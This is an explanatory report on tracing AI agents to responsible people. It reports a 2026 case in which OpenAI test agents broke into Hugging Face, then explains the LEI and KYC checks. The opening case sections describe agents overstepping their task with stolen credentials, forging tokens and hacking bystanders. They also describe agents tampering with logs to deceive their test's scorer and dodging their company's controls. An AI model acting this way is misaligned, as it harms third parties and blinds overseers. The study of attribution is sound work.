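# Tracing Who Stands Behind an Autonomous AI Agent in Markets and Infrastructure

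## From an action to the person who answers for it

Tracing an AI agent means working back from an action, such as placing an order on an exchange or logging in to a server, to the person or organisation who has to answer for it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Banks, regulators and police already trace people and companies through account records, company registers and computer logs, and many proposals for tracing agents borrow from these methods. Agents can act faster than people and in greater numbers, since one person can run hundreds of them at once. An agent may also do something nobody told it to do.

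### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline the company later published. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The public first heard of the attack on 16 July through Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an autonomous agent system but named no culprit. The company could not say which AI model drove the agents. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on a private machine, so that no provider keeps a record. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible,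 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and a Hugging Face customer. OpenAI had been running them in an internal test of its models' hacking ability. According to its August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected by the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a chronology he assembled from the video of an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. The report is later and more detailed, so 17 July is probably right.

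On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems, which nobody yet had reason to connect with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's responders found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stashed in an outside storage account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. The credentials OpenAI's agents had collected were the ones Hugging Face's intruder had taken. Hugging Face also reported that the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same storage account appeared in its own evidence. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were behind the intrusion.

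Hugging Face had plenty of evidence in the intruder's commands and its own platform's logs. While removing the intruder, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine they were working from. But the machine's owner was not the party behind the intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the machine belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs who had left a public endpoint unsecured. Modal's technology chief confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agents had hacked this customer on the way to Hugging Face.

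Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and was not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. That is odd behaviour for a thief, but it does not identify who was responsible. The OpenAI hostname looks damning in hindsight, but it was ambiguous on its own, because the evidence also included a Modal customer's machine whose owner was a victim.

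OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. It held the agents' transcripts and knew which test had produced them, but until 20 July it knew of no outside damage to compare them with. Part of the failure was inattention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

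Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the case to illustrate a more general split in the evidence. A company that hosts an AI model typically logs, for every call to the model, the input, the output, the time, the session and the account that made the call. It does not see what the agent then does in the world. The victim sees what the agent does in the world and nothing of the model calls or the account behind them. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to find out that OpenAI was the company to call. (Their remedy is to plant distinctive text where the agent will read it and have the provider search its logs for it.)

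Chocron and colleagues concede that ordinary investigation is good enough for a single incident, but each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can generate cases faster than investigators can work through them. The Hugging Face case suggests that this slightly overstates how well investigation works even for a single incident. It was about as easy as such a case can be, because one company had built the model, hosted it and run the agents, and that company was willing to talk and acknowledged its role within a day of making the connection. Even so, the link was made only a week after the attack ended, and it came out of a routine request about leaked credentials. Hugging Face might have found the link alone through the hostname, but nobody can say how long that would have taken, or whether a less open company would have confirmed it.

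### Who is involved

Four roles recur in cases like this one. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf, or under whose control, an agent acts, and who may have to answer for it. The *operator* deploys and runs the agent. The operator is often the principal, but can also be a contractor, a front, or a thief using someone else's credentials. The *model provider* is the company that hosts the AI model an agent calls and keeps records of those calls by account. An *intermediary* is any other business the agent must go through to act, such as a broker, a bank, an exchange or a cloud company.

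OpenAI was the principal, operator and model provider, and Modal was an intermediary. In most deployments different parties fill these roles, each with its own records and reasons for not sharing them. Chocron and colleagues define the operator as whoever builds the agent and holds the account with the provider. That definition works for an honest customer, but when the account is stolen, the builder and the account holder are different people, and an investigator who treats them as one will pursue the wrong person.

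### The chain

An investigator who starts with an act and wants a person has to establish six things, each from the one before:

1. **The act.** An order, a payment, a login, a command to a machine.
2. **The agent instance.** Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define this as the model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of one model can serve different people and behave quite differently.
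3. **The account.** Whatever the instance logged in with or paid through. There are usually several, for example one with the model provider and another with a broker.
4. **The account holder.** The name in the intermediary's or provider's files.
5. **The controlling person.** Whoever set the agent its task and could have stopped it.
6. **The answerable person.** Whoever a court, a regulator or a contract makes responsible.

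The chain can be longer than this, because agents hand work to other agents. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the system chose the add-on while running. The paper proposes measuring a system by the fraction of its actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, which is a stricter test than whether it keeps logs. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would have each log entry list the planning agent and the executing agent separately, along with the authority under which both acted.

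Suppose that one morning several thousand orders to buy a thinly traded share reach a stock exchange within a few seconds. The price rises, somebody sells into the rise, and the buy orders are cancelled before anyone can fill them. The exchange knows which broker sent the orders, and the broker knows they came from a client's trading system. But that system combines the output of a dozen agents into one stream, and the agent that sent the orders was only carrying out another agent's decision, so the act cannot be cleanly traced to one instance. If the agents also share an access key, the instance cannot be traced to an account of its own. The sales went through a second account at a different broker, where they seem ordinary on their own.

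Suppose the investigators match the two accounts anyway. One is in the name of a small company whose listed director lent his name for a fee and has never placed a trade. Someone else supplied the money and the instructions. When the investigators find him, he says, perhaps truthfully, that he told his agents to make a profit and never mentioned manipulation. His account is plausible, since *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites research in which trading agents arrived at pump-and-dump strategies (driving a price up to sell at the top) without anyone asking for them.

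In a hypothetical case, somebody logs in remotely to a water company's systems at three in the morning and changes the settings on several pumps. The company's log shows valid commands from a maintenance contractor's account, but not whether a human, a simple script or an AI agent sent them. By the time anyone looks, the temporary machine on which the agent ran no longer exists. Because the agent used an open-weight model, no provider has a record of its calls. The account can still be traced to the contractor, but this is misleading because an intruder had his password.

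The connection came from a rented server whose owner is either another victim or a shell company. The shell company may be a front for a criminal group working for hire or for a government that will deny involvement. In that case, even a correct identification may not lead to anyone who can be brought before a court.

Tracing fails at different points in the two examples. A market manipulator wants to withdraw money, so an account at a regulated business must eventually receive it. Tracing is more likely to fail after that, in getting from the account to the names and people behind it. An intruder at a utility may want nothing in return, in which case he needs no account of his own, and investigators can run out of evidence before they find a true name. Methods that depend on checking customers should therefore work better against the manipulator than against the intruder.

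### Four questions that look like one

"Whose agent was it?" can mean at least four things: which software acted, whose account it used, who controlled it, and who is liable. These four questions have different answers in the Hugging Face case.

The software was mostly an unreleased research model, with some help from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board, about 700 of which joined the attack. One agent that often coordinated the others had named itself PHASEONE[BIG], but such a name is only text that the agent produced. Arbel and colleagues imagine a network intrusion whose logs contain an unclaimed agent identifying itself as a particular build of Anthropic's model Claude. Even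 an accurate model name identifies only a product with a great many users, and they argue that it would be naive to conclude that Anthropic ordered the intrusion, since malice or a mistake by some user is much more likely.

The accounts belonged to people who had nothing to do with what the agents did. OpenAI's report describes an agent finding 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posting them to the message board, where any other agent could use them. OpenAI also counted four accounts on four other services that its models had entered with exposed credentials. The models used two of these accounts to relay traffic and store data. Many agents could therefore act through one account, and one agent could act through many.

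OpenAI was in control in the sense that its staff had set the task and could end it, which they began to do on 19 July. They had not ordered the intrusion and did not know about it for days. This is a weaker form of control than a person has over a hand tool, and whether an act that nobody ordered counts as the principal's is a question for the law of agency.

The question of liability remained open after the other three had been answered. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped its creator's control. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, and The Record found it unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. But Delangue asked OpenAI for remedies, including $100 million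 worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Axios reported that by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agent identity, states that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. That is true of purpose-built frameworks, but Arbel and colleagues point to the law of corporations, agency and conspiracy as existing tools for tying one party's acts to another. They call the task of connecting what an AI did to some human principal "thin" identity, as opposed to "thick" identity, which would pick out AI agents as lasting entities that the law could sanction directly. Thin identity has to come first because an inquiry into negligence cannot begin until someone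 knows which AI acted and who sent it, but it does not establish whether anyone was at fault.

Who controls an agent can matter a good deal even before anyone determines who is at fault. Schneier expects that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face had no public basis for ruling out such a model.

### Identifying beforehand and attributing afterwards

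One of two broad ways to trace an agent to a person is to establish who stands behind the agent before it acts. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which involves verifying a legal identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which tie cars to drivers through a register. The person's name can stay private. A trusted party can hold it and release it only for legal action, or the agent can prove that some real person is responsible for it without revealing who.

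*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that leading vendors of identity software already treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline, registering every agent and tying it cryptographically to a verified human or company. The paper instead argues for hiding that human's or company's name from every business involved and letting only a lawful authority recover it. Many ordinary online services are far from either arrangement. Chan and colleagues note that some can trace an agent's actions only to a pseudonymous user.

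The other way is attribution, which means using whatever evidence survives to judge, after the fact, who carried out or sponsored an act. Hugging Face and OpenAI did this between them in July. Attribution needs no prior arrangement and sometimes works on people who would never have registered, but it is slow, and much of the work falls on the victim.

Registration would probably have done little for Hugging Face. The accounts the agents used already belonged to people who weren't behind the agents, so verifying the account holders' names more carefully would have made the wrong answer look more credible. A signed statement of ownership attached to OpenAI's traffic would have helped a lot, but agents that were dodging their own company's controls had no reason to present one. Arbel and colleagues expect even innocent users to be reluctant to identify their agents, because anyone who uses an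 agent risks some liability for what it does and so would prefer, other things equal, that its actions be hard to trace. It is also far easier to start another copy of a model than to steal a human identity or set up a shell company. Identification in advance therefore works best on agents whose principals want to deal openly, or that must pass an identity check.

The basic tool for identifying someone in advance is the digital signature. It is computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly that message, but not who they were. During the July intrusion, for example, an agent used Hugging Face's own signing material to forge an access token, then used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file.

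Attributing an action afterwards depends mostly on logs. A log is a list of events that a computer system records as they happen, usually with the time, the account and the action. It covers only what that system could detect, and anyone with enough control over the system can alter or erase it. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had put considerable effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions to deceive the program that scored their test. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face matched logs the agents had left on the Modal customer's machine against the logs of its own platform.

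## The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for organisations that take part in financial transactions. It helps identify the account holder, who is one link in the chain from an act to a person. Each company has one code, and every bank, broker and regulator that deals with the company can file its records under it. An LEI identifies one entity, but by itself it is not evidence of who is using the code.

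### What went wrong in 2008

Regulators wanted a Legal Entity Identifier because of the collapse of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, in September 2008. Lehman had done business through a great many separate companies, and nobody could quickly work out who owed what to which of them. During the crisis, neither firms nor regulators could accurately assess exposures to troubled companies, according to the US Office of Financial Research's *Milestone Reached for the Global Initiative to Establish a Legal Entity Identifier* (2012).

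Even the number of Lehman companies is uncertain. Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017) gives a figure of up to 8,000, which came from the lead lawyer in the bankruptcy. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), published on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, counts 209 registered subsidiaries and reports insolvency proceedings involving more than eighty jurisdictions. The two counts presumably use different definitions.

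Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, had roughly 3,500 subsidiaries of its own. Money and Banking calculates that this made 3,500 × 8,000 = 28 million possible pairs of companies, any of which might have had a contract. Most surely had none, but anyone who wanted Morgan Stanley's total exposure to Lehman had to find the pairs that did, and different parts of the same bank often used different names and codes for one counterparty. *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gives the example of J.P. Morgan. Records might list it as "Morgan", "JPM" or "JP Morgan", and software could treat these as different firms.

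The financial industry had tried several times to agree on a shared code. The FSB said these attempts failed because each firm preferred its own system, since adopting another would cost it more, and because early adopters gained little while few others used the code. It concluded that regulators would probably have to make the code compulsory in some areas, and the G20 governments endorsed its plan in June 2012.

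### How a company gets a code

ISO 17442, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the rules for the code. The second edition, *Financial services — Legal entity identifier (LEI)* (2019), covers companies, trusts, partnerships, investment funds and government bodies. It excludes natural persons, except when they act in a business capacity, as sole traders do.

Issuers, which include stock exchanges, business registries and data companies, assign Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs). The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation founded in 2014, accredits the issuers and publishes all the records in one free database. A committee of public authorities, the LEI Regulatory Oversight Committee (LEI ROC), oversees GLEIF.

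A company must apply for an LEI itself or explicitly authorise someone else to do so. It supplies its official name, addresses, legal form and, if it has one, business registry number. The issuer must check these details against reliable sources before publishing them, and the company should confirm them at least once a year, usually for a fee. Under the LEI ROC's rules, a company can have only one LEI, and nobody else can ever receive that code, even after the company has closed. A company may move to another issuer and keep its code.

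### The 20 characters

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover has the code 213800WSGIIZCXF1P572. It breaks down as follows.

| Characters | In this code | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 2138 | Prefix of the issuer that first assigned the code, here the London Stock Exchange |
| 5–6 | 00 | Reserved, set to zero |
| 7–18 | WSGIIZCXF1P5 | The part specific to the entity |
| 19–20 | 72 | Check digits |

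The check digits catch typing errors. To test a code, replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divide the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Here W becomes 32, S becomes 28 and so on, which gives a number of 30 digits:

213800322816181835123315125572

That is too long for most calculators, but it can be divided in pieces, carrying each remainder to the front of the next piece:

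- 213800322 ÷ 97 leaves 3
- **3**8161818 ÷ 97 leaves 78
- **78**3512331 ÷ 97 leaves 69
- **69**5125572 ÷ 97 leaves 1

So the code is well formed. If someone types the last character before the check digits as 6 instead of 5, the long number grows by 100 and the remainder becomes 4, which lets a computer reject the code at once.

The issuer calculated the check digits, 72, in a similar way. It put 00 in their place, divided the resulting number by 97, and subtracted the remainder, 26, from 98. Unlike a digital signature, this calculation uses no secret key, so anyone can forge a code that passes the test by inventing 18 characters and calculating the check digits. Confirming that a code exists requires looking it up in GLEIF's database.

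### Who is who, and who owns whom

The database records each company's name, addresses and registry details, known as "who is who" data. Since 2017 GLEIF has also collected "who owns whom" data, which is supposed to show the group a company belongs to. Without it, LEIs would have been little use against the Lehman problem, since each of the 8,000 companies would have had a code but nothing in the database would have linked them.

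GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* defines an owner as an "accounting consolidating parent", and a company reports both its direct and its ultimate one. Consolidated accounts present a group of companies as if they were one business, and the ultimate parent is the highest legal entity whose consolidated accounts include the company. The overseers chose this definition because it works for both banks and manufacturers, it differs less between countries than it used to, and outside auditors regularly review how companies apply it. They accepted that accountants had designed it for a different purpose, to inform investors.

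A beneficial owner, unlike a parent, is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the papers. Suppose a man owns all of a holding company, which owns a trading company. If the holding company prepares consolidated accounts, the trading company reports it as its parent. The holding company reports no parent, because the man is not a legal entity with group accounts of his own. Both reports are correct, but neither names him. If he owned the trading company directly, it would have no parent to report. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) suggested that the system's managers consider adding beneficial owners. For now, finding them depends mostly on the checks that banks make on their customers.

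### The record so far

GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3,106,013 active codes at the end of June 2026, where "active" covers every code that has not been retired. Only 1,926,977 of them, or 62%, were in good standing. The other 38% had lapsed, meaning their annual renewal was overdue.

The lapse rate varies widely by country. It was 97.8% in China, which had about 101,000 codes, but excluding China would only lower the world rate to about 36%. The rates in Belize (79.6%) and Seychelles (68.7%) may matter more for tracing because both are popular places to register offshore companies, though each has only one or two thousand codes.

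The basic data are in better shape. Issuers had fully checked the "who is who" details of 87.9% of codes against public sources. The ownership data look excellent in the headline, where 99% of registrants have reported on their parents. But "reported" includes explaining why there is no parent to show. GLEIF's breakdown for direct parents is:

| What the entity reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| A parent that has an LEI | 4% |
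| A parent without an LEI | 4% |
| No parent under the accounting definition | 89% |
| Information that is not public | 3% |

Only 8% reported having a parent, and 92% claimed an exception. Many companies stand alone, and many belong directly to a person or a family, so claiming an exception doesn't mean a company is hiding something. But an investigator trying to trace a company to whoever is behind it will usually find no parent listed. Even where both companies had an LEI, issuers had fully corroborated only 51.2% of the direct-parent links, and 42.6% rested on the entity's own word.

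Coverage is uneven too. In 2019 the FSB found that LEIs identified the reporting party for close to 100% by value of over-the-counter derivatives (contracts traded privately, without an exchange) in most of its member jurisdictions. But only 2% to 7% of eligible entities in Canada, the European Union and the United States had an LEI, and the share was far lower elsewhere. The number of LEIs has a little more than doubled since then, so most eligible entities must still lack one. This is tolerable for measuring risk, because big firms hold most of it, but it is a bigger problem for tracing, where the company of interest may be small, new and obscure.

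### "No LEI, no trade"

The best test of what makes companies adopt the code came in January 2018, when the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation took effect. Investment firms had to report their transactions to regulators and identify every client that was a legal person by its LEI. *ESMA grants last-minute relief on LEI requirements under MiFID II* (Hamblin, 2017) quotes a slogan from the weeks beforehand, "No LEI, no trade". According to a briefing note from ICMA, a bond-market trade association, the original checks required a regulator's system to reject a report if the LEI was missing or if its issue date was later than the trade. The duty applied wherever the client was based, even if the client's own country had no such requirement, according to McCann FitzGerald's *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed*.

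Two weeks before MiFID II took effect, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) learned that not all firms would get codes from their clients in time, and it allowed firms to serve clients without one for six months. ESMA did not extend this period, citing a significant increase in coverage among both clients and issuers of securities (*MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018*, 2018).

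The number of LEIs rose from 683,040 in October 2017, according to Money and Banking, to more than 1.4 million by the FSB's review in May 2019. The rule was not the only cause, because the EU also revised its reporting requirements for derivatives in November 2017. But both were mandates, and the FSB found that adoption had generally been much lower where regulators merely encouraged the code. In March 2026, India's central bank made the LEI compulsory for everyone in the financial markets it regulates. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) reports that the number of Indian codes grew by 7.1% in the following quarter, the fastest rate anywhere.

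Renewal follows the same pattern. European firms had to make sure that a client had a code, but not that the client kept it up to date. The roughly 350,000 parties to derivative contracts who had to report under EU rules, however, always had to renew, and the FSB gives a lapse rate below 1% in their reports. *LEI renewal* (2026), by LEI Worldwide, which sells registrations, calculates that 60% of American codes and 55% of British ones had lapsed in April 2026, against 15% in India, where the central bank ties the code to companies' banking. Companies apparently get an identifier when they cannot do business without one, and neglect it once they can. The fee is small, but most of the benefit goes to regulators and large banks.

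### What an investigator can do with it

An LEI is most useful for matching records from different institutions. In the invented case of the manipulated share, one broker saw the buying and another saw the selling. If the same company had held both accounts, a regulator could have matched them by sorting the two brokers' reports by LEI, even if the brokers spelled the company's name differently. The FSB lists such tracking across institutions and countries among the code's benefits. The LEI record also shows where the company is registered, so an investigator can work out which registry or court to approach next. But if two companies with the same secret owner had held the accounts, their LEIs would differ and the database might not link them.

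The trader's shell company could have had a valid LEI. Its name and address would match the business register, because the company exists. Its record could be fully corroborated, with no parent reported, and every entry would be true. An issuer checks that a company is the one it claims to be, but not whether its director runs it or lent his name for a fee. The LEI would help investigators find the shell company faster, but it would not show them who was behind it.

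Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, insisted in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that a code stays valid after it lapses. He is right for old transactions, since the code still points only to the same company. But that company may be hard to find now if it has moved, merged or changed its name, and the FSB warns that a company whose name change went unrecorded could end up with a second LEI. Issuers generally can't correct a record without the company's agreement, so an error reported by an outsider may stay uncorrected. LEI Worldwide finds that the most common reason for a lapse is that the employee who registered the code has changed jobs, in which case the listed contact would also be a poor place to start.

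A private individual can't have an LEI, so someone who sets a few dozen agents to trade from a personal account is outside the system unless he does it as a business. This limit also affects companies, because their ultimate owners are always human beings.

Finally, an impostor can quote a genuine code. Jaguar Land Rover's is public, passes the modulo-97 test and leads to an accurate record, and an agent unconnected to the company could enter it in an order form. The ordinary LEI can't show whether an agent represents the company, because the company and the impostor would both send the same 20 characters. In a regulated market, the impostor would also have to fool the broker, who is supposed to know the client and who puts the code in the report. An ordinary website may have no such check. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026), written by GLEIF's current chief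 executive, calls for ways to verify that an agent represents the organisation it names, and promotes a digitally signed version of the LEI for the purpose.

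## Customer checks and beneficial owners

The Legal Entity Identifier does not show who is behind a company, so the banks and brokers that take the company on as a customer have to find out. Their legal duty to establish who their customers are and to monitor what they do is called "know your customer" (KYC). The duty also applies to some other businesses, including casinos and firms that set up companies for clients. Most of the rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Nearly every country has agreed to follow its standards.

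### Opening an account

Suppose the shell company in the share-manipulation example applies to a broker for a trading account. The broker first *identifies* the customer by collecting the company's name, address and registration number, and the names and birth dates of the people acting for it. The broker then *verifies* these details against an independent source, such as the business register or the director's passport. Online, the director usually photographs the passport and records a short video of his face, and software compares the face in the video with the passport photo.

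Next the broker has to identify the company's *beneficial owner*, often starting with a form the customer fills in. The broker also gives the customer a *risk rating*. A local dentist with savings would rate low. A month-old company with a foreign director and no obvious business should rate high, and the broker should then ask where the money comes from.

Once the account is open, the broker *monitors* it, mostly with software that compares the customer's activity with what they said to expect. If a company that described itself as a furniture importer sends four thousand orders in a minute, the software should raise an alert. If the broker can't find an innocent explanation, it *reports* its suspicion to a government office without telling the customer. In the United States, that office is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

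Customer checks are useful to an investigator because they produce a file. With a court order or a regulator's demand, the investigator can get a name, a copy of a passport, a phone number and a record of where the money went. But the broker does most of the checking before the first trade. The checks link a person to an account, and if an AI agent logs in a month later with the right access key, its activity is linked to that same person, no matter who is running the agent.

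### Staying under 25%

A company can have thousands of shareholders, so the rules need a cut-off, usually 25%. American banks must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. European and British rules also use 25%, with a separate test for people who control a company by other means.

The ownership test is easy to pass under. Say a man owns 51% of Alder Ltd, Alder owns 51% of Birch Ltd, and Birch owns 51% of Cedar Ltd, which holds the trading account. Unconnected investors own the rest of each company. To find his indirect share of Cedar, multiply along the chain:

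0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133, or 13.3%

His indirect share of Cedar is well below 25%. Yet he outvotes everyone else at Alder, so he decides how Alder votes at Birch and controls Cedar through Birch. With only two links his share would have been 26%, so the third company takes him below the 25% threshold.

A broker that multiplies percentages will miss him unless it also properly applies the control test, which identifies him because he has a majority at every step. The American requirement to name a person who runs the company may not reveal him, since Cedar can truthfully name its managing director.

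A cruder method is to split the shares. For example, five people might hold 20% each, with four of them privately agreeing to vote as the fifth tells them. No owner reaches the 25% threshold, and the agreement doesn't appear in any register. Under FATF's standard, a bank that can find no owner should record a senior manager instead, so the file may end up listing the director who lent his name for a fee. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the scheme then needs eleven shareholders instead of five.

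### Posing as customers

All this assumes that firms ask customers who they are. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested that in 2010–11. They posed as 21 invented consultants, each with a common name from his supposed country, and emailed firms that form and sell shell companies. Each consultant wanted to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would have to send.

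*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman) covers 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. The team published its results in overlapping publications, so the totals vary. One paper covers 1,264 firms in 182 countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries.

FATF's rules require such a firm to see certified proof of the customer's identity. The researchers classed a reply as compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary scan, and non-compliant if it asked for no identification. About 60% of the emails got no answer. Of the replies, 22% offered a company without asking for identification, and 48%, including that 22%, did not require certified documents.

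Firms in tax havens, the places with the worst reputations, were the least likely to offer an untraceable company. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) convert the results into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers such a company. It was more than 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes FATF's founders. The United States stood out because 274 of the 660 firms that replied (42%) offered a company without asking for identification, although 78% of the emails there went unanswered, perhaps because most U.S. firms deal only with Americans.

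Findley and colleagues point to pressure from rich countries to explain why the Cayman Islands did better than Delaware. Rich countries spent the 2000s threatening offshore centres over their secrecy but did not apply the same standard at home. Cost is a poor excuse for weak checks, since firms in poor countries did better than firms in rich ones. Allred and colleagues compared three of the grades FATF had given each country with what that country's firms did. Two of the grades predicted nothing, and the third, for being able to find companies' owners, explained less than 4% of the variation.

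The researchers also varied the emails at random, to see what would make firms more careful. For firms outside the United States, Findley and colleagues report these results:

| What the email added | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (customer from a small, rich, low-corruption country) | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| FATF's rules require identification | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
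| The same, and breaking them may bring penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Customer from a high-corruption country, working in government procurement | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Customer with hints of a link to terrorism | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Allred and colleagues found that citing the law made almost no difference to how firms responded, except in tax havens. Offering money lowered the share of firms that asked for certified documents, which the researchers count as a fall in compliance. But it also lowered the share that offered an untraceable company. Some firms seem to have become suspicious and stopped replying.

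In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, which enforces federal tax law, made firms less likely to offer a company without identification but no more likely to ask for certified documents. Such offers fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, while the share asking for certified documents stayed at 0.4%.

### Ten years later

The team repeated the exercise in 2020–21, with about 5,400 approaches drawn from a larger pool of more than 6,000 firms. In between, governments had rewritten a great many rules. FATF had revised its standards in 2012, Britain and the EU had set up registers of beneficial owners, and the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, had made shell companies front-page news. Findley and colleagues set the two rounds side by side:

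| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |

More firms turned the customer away, which may be a good sign. But among those still willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30% to about 40%. The global Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10.

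The researchers rightly treat this comparison with caution. They searched harder for firms the second time, some sellers had closed (including Mossack Fonseca), and new ones had opened. A change of one or two percentage points could come from these differences in the pool. Still, it is hard to see an improvement in these figures, even though a decade of new law was supposed to produce one.

They suggest this may be because the decade's main reform, the public register of owners, relied on what people reported without checking it. The British register listed a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in Heaven, and a "Mr XXXXXX". The experiment counts only requests for identity documents, so it would not have detected any benefit from the registers.

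A company is of limited use to a launderer without a bank account, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), they legally formed twelve companies and emailed 12,000 banks and other financial firms, in every country, asking to open a corporate account. They assigned the companies to the firms at random. Using regulators' manuals, they made some companies look safe and others alarming by changing the place of registration and the wording of the email.

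Banks responded slightly differently to the riskiest profiles and almost identically to the rest. Promising more business had no significant effect either, even when the company's stated turnover rose from $500,000 to $30 million. Other scholars, surveyed beforehand, had expected banks to respond to risk. The authors attribute the result to bank staff following a standard script, which leaves little room to judge whether one customer looks odder than another.

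The share of banks that complied is less clear, because the 2022 paper pools the bank study with the second shell-company round and puts the non-compliant share at 4% in its text but 7.3% in its table. Both studies also measure what firms wrote in emails. A bank that replies warmly might still demand a passport before opening the account, so the results are better evidence of how firms sort customers than of how many anonymous accounts exist.

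In 2026 American regulators proposed that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and that supervisors pursue "significant or systemic" failures over isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Concentrating on higher-risk customers is sensible if banks can identify them, but the experiment suggests they are bad at this.

### Passing the check

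A firm can also follow every rule and still record the wrong person. The simplest way to make this happen is to use a *nominee*, someone who holds shares or a directorship on another's behalf. The nominee's passport is real and his face matches it, but his documents don't show whose instructions he follows. Nominees are legal in many countries and have honest uses.

Control of an account can also pass to someone else after the check. People rent out their bank or exchange accounts, often for a small fee and sometimes without understanding what the account is for. Thieves take over other accounts with stolen passwords. The customer file still correctly records who opened the account, even though someone else now controls it. Monitoring is the only KYC step that could catch this, and it works by spotting behaviour unusual for the customer. That gets harder once customers routinely let software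 trade and pay for them, because activity at odd hours or inhuman speed is no longer suspicious.

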